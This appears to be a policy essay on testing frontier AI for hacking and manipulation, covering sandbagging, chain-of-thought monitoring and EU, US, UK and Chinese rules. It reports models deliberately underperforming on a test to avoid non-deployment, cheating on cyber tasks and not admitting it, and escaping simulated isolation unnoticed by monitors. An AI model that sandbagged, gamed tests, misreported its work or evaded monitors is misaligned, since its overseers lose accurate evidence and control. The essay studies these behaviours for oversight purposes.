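Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would directly undermine tests of ability. In December 2025, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on its research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to a summary of that report by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could sometimes sandbag when researchers prompted them to, but there was no evidence yet that they did it spontaneously.

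Some experiments fall between these two cases. In a 2025 study of scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o3 came across documents stating that a high score on a chemistry test would prevent its deployment. In some runs, it then answered questions wrongly on purpose. Nobody had told it to, but the researchers had supplied the motive. They could tell that the errors were deliberate because o3 explained them in its written reasoning.

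Competent sandbagging would be hard to notice, so the lack of evidence for spontaneous sandbagging does not rule it out. Still, the misbehaviour that AISI has caught most often in cyber tests is models cheating to get higher scores, as one would expect if their training had mostly rewarded success. Sandbagging is therefore a plausible future problem, but insufficient elicitation is a much more likely explanation for most of the low scores that testers see today.

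AISI has tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. In an exercise it reported in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform selectively, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Examining the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance, but it also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

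Not knowing whether a model deliberately underperformed before training is a serious problem when assessing whether it can be trusted. It matters much less when assessing whether the model can hack, because the score after training is more useful either way. But only testers with permission to train the model can obtain that score.

### Reading internal activity

A model computes long lists of numbers at every stage of processing text. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a particular concept. They can then watch for a pattern, or suppress it to see what changes. In 2024, Casper and colleagues hoped that such tools would give stronger assurance about what a model knows and can do.

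Methods for examining a model's internals have so far made a narrow contribution to real assessments. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's outputs often mentioned being in a test. Its researchers identified internal patterns associated with recognising a test, suppressed them, and reran some of the tests. According to the model's system card, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. Some of the model's good behaviour had therefore probably depended on recognising the test, though suppressing a pattern can also disturb other processing in a model.

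Interpretability was useful here as a check on a behavioural test, but the researchers still had to watch what the model did. In AISI's sandbagging exercise, methods that used models' internal activity were promising but prone to false alarms.

Developers still rate a model's danger by its behaviour. OpenAI's published evidence for rating Astra as Critical consisted of benchmarks and an expert-led assessment. A reliable way to read hacking ability from a model's internal activity would be a major advance, because testers would no longer depend on finding the instructions that bring out that ability. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques for monitoring models as new, with poorly understood limits.

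### Reading written reasoning

Many recent models write out reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, a command that copies a file looks the same whether the model is making a backup or stealing data, but the written reasoning may reveal which.

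According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitors reading chains of thought had already caught models gaming their tasks, deliberately inventing information and scheming. This monitoring works best when a harmful act needs complex reasoning, because models of the standard design cannot do long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. It is therefore better suited to detecting hacking than manipulation. A model would probably need to plan a 32-step attack in writing, but it could write a reply that plays on someone's guilt without any planning.

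Chain-of-thought monitoring has always depended on conditions that could change. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design choices affect it. Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported an encouraging result: models could rarely shape their written reasoning on purpose. OpenAI began to publish a measure of this ability in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

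The later evidence is worse for monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded in December, from pre-release tests, that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. They expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

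Wang and colleagues' finding is the more troubling of the two, because better text prediction is one of developers' main aims in training. Changes in design may add to the effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model could do more computation before it writes a word.

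Without writing out its working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to AISI figures reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest of these environments, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only

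0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of them. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result is a warning about monitors that see only actions, and a reason to worry about losing access to the reasoning.

Weaker monitoring also makes favourable trends harder to interpret. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and its monitor catches 90% of cases, while its successor misbehaves 60 times and the monitor catches 45%. The developer would see detected cases fall from 90 to 27, a drop of 70%, although actual misbehaviour fell by 40%.

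Even a complete record of a model's reasoning might not be enough to characterise the model. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave its answer. A monitor could follow every step of a sales pitch and still miss why the model recommended that product.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats successful monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. It proposes an indicator for each condition. If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest condition in the sequence that no longer holds shows where monitoring first failed.

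Training might repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning other training had made less useful to monitors, and the reasoning became more useful in all three. Because no monitor takes part in the training, the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. These results are promising, but reasoning that predicts an output well can still leave out something important.

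### Checking a break-in and checking a manipulation

A program can mark a cyber test, which is a clear advantage over a test of manipulation. But if a model finds the answer through a fault in the test, the program still gives it full marks for a skill it may not have. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

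AISI used a second model to look for cheating, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the second model may have missed some cases. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model being tested tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The model would have scored zero on the task, even though its attempt was evidence of considerable initiative.

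Testers can correct for this by reading the record of what the model did, but they have no equivalent record of what happened in a participant's mind. A person who changes their answer after a conversation may have been persuaded by a good argument, given in to pressure or wanted to please the researcher. This difficulty partly explains Akbulut and colleagues' finding that more manipulative cues did not reliably produce a larger effect.

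Assessing manipulation also means judging the model's intent, which hacking tests mostly avoid. An exploit works regardless of why the model wrote it, but a false statement counts as deception only if it is deliberate. A persuasive model that gives a wrong statistic may have made it up to win the argument, or it may have made a mistake. Experimenters can settle this in advance by giving the model a hidden goal, as Akbulut's team did, but then they have supplied the intent they might have wanted to detect. In ordinary use, the best evidence of intent may be the model's written reasoning, so if models stop writing it down, assessments of manipulation could lose more than assessments of hacking.

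Negative results are weaker for manipulation too. Testers can restore a computer to its original state and let the model attack it again, but a person remembers the previous conversation. People also differ much more than copies of the same machine. Suppose a chatbot has a severe effect on one user in 200. A study of 300 people would include none of these users with a probability of

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

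Even if it included one or two of them, they would barely change the average. Ten million users would include about 50,000.

Testers can have a model attack a simulated network as hard as it can, but it would be unethical to have it try equally hard to manipulate a person. The upper limit of a model's ability to manipulate is therefore likely to remain less certain than that of its ability to hack, even with better tests.

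### What companies know and do not publish

Outsiders may be uncertain about a model because the company that tested it kept the results to itself, rather than because the model is opaque. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers carried out most evaluations of unreleased and proprietary models themselves and disclosed their methods and results selectively.

A developer can usually read its model's written reasoning even when it withholds that text from outsiders. A survey of products in *Beyond Training* (2026) found that, as of May, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left reasoning out by default. A customer investigating a suspicious action may therefore have much less evidence than the developer. A model that reasons without writing anything poses a separate problem, because the developer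 has no text to read either.

The debate over Astra involved both problems. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the model reasoned less in visible text. She pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. OpenAI has since published the relationship between how well its models predict text and how well they reason without writing out their steps. draganover wants every leading developer to do the same, which would let outsiders compare them.

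Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. Details of a hacking test could help attackers, and competitors can use a model's full reasoning to train their own. Government testers also withhold information. AISI's December results included an advanced model, code-named DERWENT, without disclosing which company had made it. Its unnoticed escape rate in the same simulation was 32%. This figure helps show how the field is changing, but nobody outside AISI can use it to decide whether to trust a particular product.

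Publication rules or confidential access for outside testers could quickly reduce how much companies withhold, but they would do little about opacity, since a company can't disclose what it doesn't know. A company can also use opacity as an excuse. If it says that nobody can be sure what its model will do, outsiders can still ask how many tests it ran, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how often the model failed.

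### When tests of behaviour are enough

People make sound decisions about many things they can't explain. Regulators approve some medicines because they work in trials, before anyone understands how. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a related case for black-box tests of AI, arguing that testers can easily query a model repeatedly, their methods don't depend on its inner workings, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and accepts that some situations call for more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears to.

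The claim about faithfulness is too strong for today's models. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models behaved differently in tests than in use, whereas a medicine does not react to being in a trial. A test also covers only the version, tools and computing budget that the testers used.

But a decision may not require a full and accurate account of what the model does. One well-checked case of a model succeeding at a dangerous task can be enough to justify stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not have to understand how Astra finds flaws in browsers to conclude that the public should not have unrestricted access to that ability. When negative results are too weak to rule out a capability, a company can also treat that uncertainty as a reason for caution, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

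Behavioural tests are least adequate when a developer wants to relax safeguards because a model failed at the harmful tasks it was tested on. The developer then has to show that the testers made enough attempts, used suitable tasks, could train the model and checked for sandbagging. A well-funded team can do most of this for hacking, at least when the model is clearly weak. No one yet knows how to do it for manipulation when the model will talk with millions of people.

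## 2024 to 2026: how governments define and test these capabilities

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most advanced models to assess them for manipulation, although nobody can yet measure it well. Most other governments focus their rules and tests for advanced AI on cyberattacks and weapons, or rely on companies to cooperate.

### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation in two places. One set of rules covers general-purpose models, and Article 5 bans certain manipulative AI systems whatever model they run on. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German network regulator, a system falls under the ban only if all four of these conditions hold:

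1. Someone sells the system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, because the effect alone can satisfy the third condition. This spares regulators some of the difficulty of proving what a model or its developer intended. They still have to show that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a choice they would not otherwise have made.

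The fourth condition requires what El-Sayed and colleagues call outcome harm, or at least the likelihood of it, which makes the ban much narrower than the definition of manipulation they use. The Act's preamble describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect, particularly on physical or psychological health or financial interests, and includes harm that builds up over time.

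An investment assistant that exploits fear to move people's retirement savings into a bad fund could meet all four conditions. The same technique probably would not meet them if it only cost someone a two-dollar bonus. A chatbot that covertly changes someone's vote is a harder case, because the voter loses neither health nor money. The words "in particular" allow for other kinds of harm, so a court could decide either way.

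The ban has applied since February 2025. Wider enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with responsibility shared among the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 5 does not specify any tests for developers to run before release.

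### Manipulation and cyber offence in the Code of Practice

The testing duties come from the Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the accompanying safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

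*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one voluntary way for developers to meet their binding legal duties. Signatories must always assess four risks, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI lists the same four in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The Code defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A model can contribute by making attacks much easier for newcomers or making experts' attacks much more damaging. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, where the targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This covers both influence operations and persuasive conversations. The Code emphasises influence that people cannot detect, but does not require manipulation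 to be hidden. A chatbot that seriously harmed a few ordinary users would probably fall outside this definition, though Article 5 might still cover it.

For each of the four risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may use other criteria only for other risks. OpenAI has signed the Code, but its framework gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, which appears to fall short of this requirement. OpenAI may have given the AI Office unpublished tiers, since signatories must give the office the full framework but have to publish at most a summary. Google DeepMind does have a manipulation level, but its wording, "systematically and substantially", is hard to call measurable.

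### Tests, outside assessors and reports

Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. The Code addresses several weaknesses that make a low test score hard to trust. Testers have to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the relevant attackers would, and use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging. They should get enough computing power for long runs and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

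They also need enough time. Under the Code, 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most tests. That may be plenty for a cyber range that a model can finish in a day, but it is too short for a study of slow influence like Velez and colleagues' study of covert persuasion, which took 12 weeks.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that has already passed or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could matter more for manipulation than for hacking, because several well-established organisations already test models on cyber ranges, while manipulation experiments with thousands of participants require different skills.

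By the release date, the developer must normally send the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The report includes the test results, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. Signatories update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed. They must also report developments that affect oversight, and the Code gives the example of written reasoning that people find harder to read. The AI Office can therefore expect OpenAI to report the concern about Astra's reasoning directly.

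After an accident or misuse, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Days to report after the developer learns of its role |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

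The table has no separate row for manipulation. A developer would have to report it only if it led to one of the listed harms, for example if a chatbot contributed to a user's death. Even then, someone would first have to notice that manipulation had led to the harm.

### Who signed, and what the EU can enforce

Kroet (2025) reported that August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and neither Moonshot nor any other major Chinese developer is on the list.

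Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but must show compliance another way. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Signing therefore mostly makes a company's obligations more predictable.

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

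Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. On 11 September, when asked about the accidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

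By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from three civil society organisations urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The organisations objected that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU has too little capacity to check.

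They have a point. The Code's drafters had recommended a team of 200 people for the whole Act, with 100 of them in a safety unit. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff in July 2026. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

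A recall would also do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They must state in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any.

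A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss or damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
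- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Manipulation is not on the list, though it could qualify as a means of committing one of the crimes, since theft includes theft by false pretences. If a model working alone cheated people out of $5,000 each, it would need more than

$1,000,000,000 / $5,000 = 200,000

victims, and a court would have to treat all of these frauds as a single incident. A campaign that swung an election would not qualify at all.

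The cyber part also has a gap, because it excludes attacks carried out with meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude did most of the work, but people chose the targets and approved important steps. A court might regard this as meaningful oversight, so a similar attack might not count, however much damage it did.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reporting rules have no equivalent provision for deception of the public.

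New York's legislature first passed a version of its RAISE Act that covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons or by crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The state later agreed to bring the law closer to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

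Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. In July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits let an outsider check whether a company kept the promises in its framework, but they are much less useful for assessing manipulation risks if the company has promised nothing about them.

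### Testing and export controls in Washington

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, belongs to the Commerce Department and tests models before release if their developers agree. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). The department's 2025 description of CAISI's work gives priority to cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It mentions malign foreign influence only from rival countries' AI systems.

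On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave officials 60 days to design a benchmark for identifying "covered frontier models" and a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine them up to 30 days before release. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

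The benchmark is meant to measure danger in cybersecurity specifically, according to Just Security. HSF Kramer (2026) adds that the review extends to other national-security concerns. Officials could conceivably count foreign influence campaigns among these, but outsiders cannot tell because the threshold is classified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The administration reportedly completed the arrangement in early August and declined to publish it.

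Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much stronger measure. In a letter of 12 June, it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to models and access to them as unprecedented. The letter did not forbid sales to Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it had to withdraw both models for all users. The department later authorised access for specific trusted partners, and the models returned on 1 July.

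In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* was more critical, objecting that the action was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It reported that Amazon's account of a way to bypass the model's safeguards had apparently prompted the action.

OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

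In October 2026 the legal publication Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that these measures amount to licensing in practice, despite the order's disclaimer. The Center for American Progress had made the same case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A company can legally decline the voluntary review, but it knows that the government can shut down its product with a letter and that Anthropic's models were offline for more than two weeks.

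The argument convincingly describes how a large developer has to behave, but it overstates the law, since a company that releases a model without consulting anyone has broken no rule until a letter arrives. In some respects the arrangement is worse for companies than a licence would be, because a licence applicant would normally know the standard to meet and could challenge a refusal. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

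### Voluntary access in Britain and content rules in China

AISI has tested more advanced models than most regulators see, but no law obliges companies to let it. The EU Code's drafters recommended AISI's methods of recruiting experts, and remarked that it did not even have regulation to enforce. It can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it cannot delay a release, demand a company's records or fine anyone. In early 2025 the UK government repeated its promise to impose binding requirements on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models.

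The voluntary arrangement has some advantages. Developers have given AISI unusual access, including to a version of GPT-6 Astra without its cyber filters, perhaps partly because AISI cannot punish them for the results. AISI can also study risks that no statute defines, and its researchers helped run Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiments on political persuasion. The weakness is that a company with something to hide can stop cooperating.

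China regulates influence mainly by controlling content. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Under a national standard, providers should test whether a model's answers contain forbidden material, such as incitement against the state or discrimination. These tests don't measure whether the answers change anyone's mind. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets thresholds for manipulation, but it is not law.

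### One persuasive model under each set of rules

Suppose a large American company develops a model that is far better than skilled people at talking others into harmful choices, but cannot solve an entry-level hacking puzzle. The company has signed the EU Code, earns more than $500 million a year and wants to sell the model worldwide.

| Rules | Who must test it for manipulation? | Who must be told? | What must happen next? |
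|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company and, with some exceptions, outside evaluators | The AI Office, normally by the release date | No release until the company judges the risk acceptable |
| EU Article 5 | Nobody in advance | Nobody in advance | Nobody may sell or use a system that meets the four conditions |
| California, New York and Illinois | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Probably nothing, unless the company's own framework covers manipulation |
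| US federal government | Nobody; CAISI could test it by agreement | Nobody | Nothing, unless officials see a threat to national security |
| United Kingdom | Nobody; AISI could test it by agreement | Nobody | Nothing |
| China | The company, for forbidden content only | The authorities, before a public launch | The company removes forbidden content |

If the abilities were reversed, the model would get attention almost everywhere. The state laws name cyberattacks, the federal benchmark measures hacking, and both CAISI and AISI would ask to test it. The federal government might also restrict it within days, as it did with Fable 5.

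The EU is therefore the only one of these governments that clearly requires a test of the persuasive model's dangerous ability. But the company chooses the tiers, selects the tests and decides what risk is acceptable. The AI Office may not see the report until the day the model goes on sale, so it would often have to decide whether to withdraw a product that people already use. To justify withdrawal, it would also need evidence about manipulation that may take months to collect.

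If the company had not signed the Code, it would still have to assess the model's systemic risks under the Act, but could propose its own method. If it kept the model out of the EU, it could probably sell it in the United States and Britain without measuring the model's ability to manipulate people.
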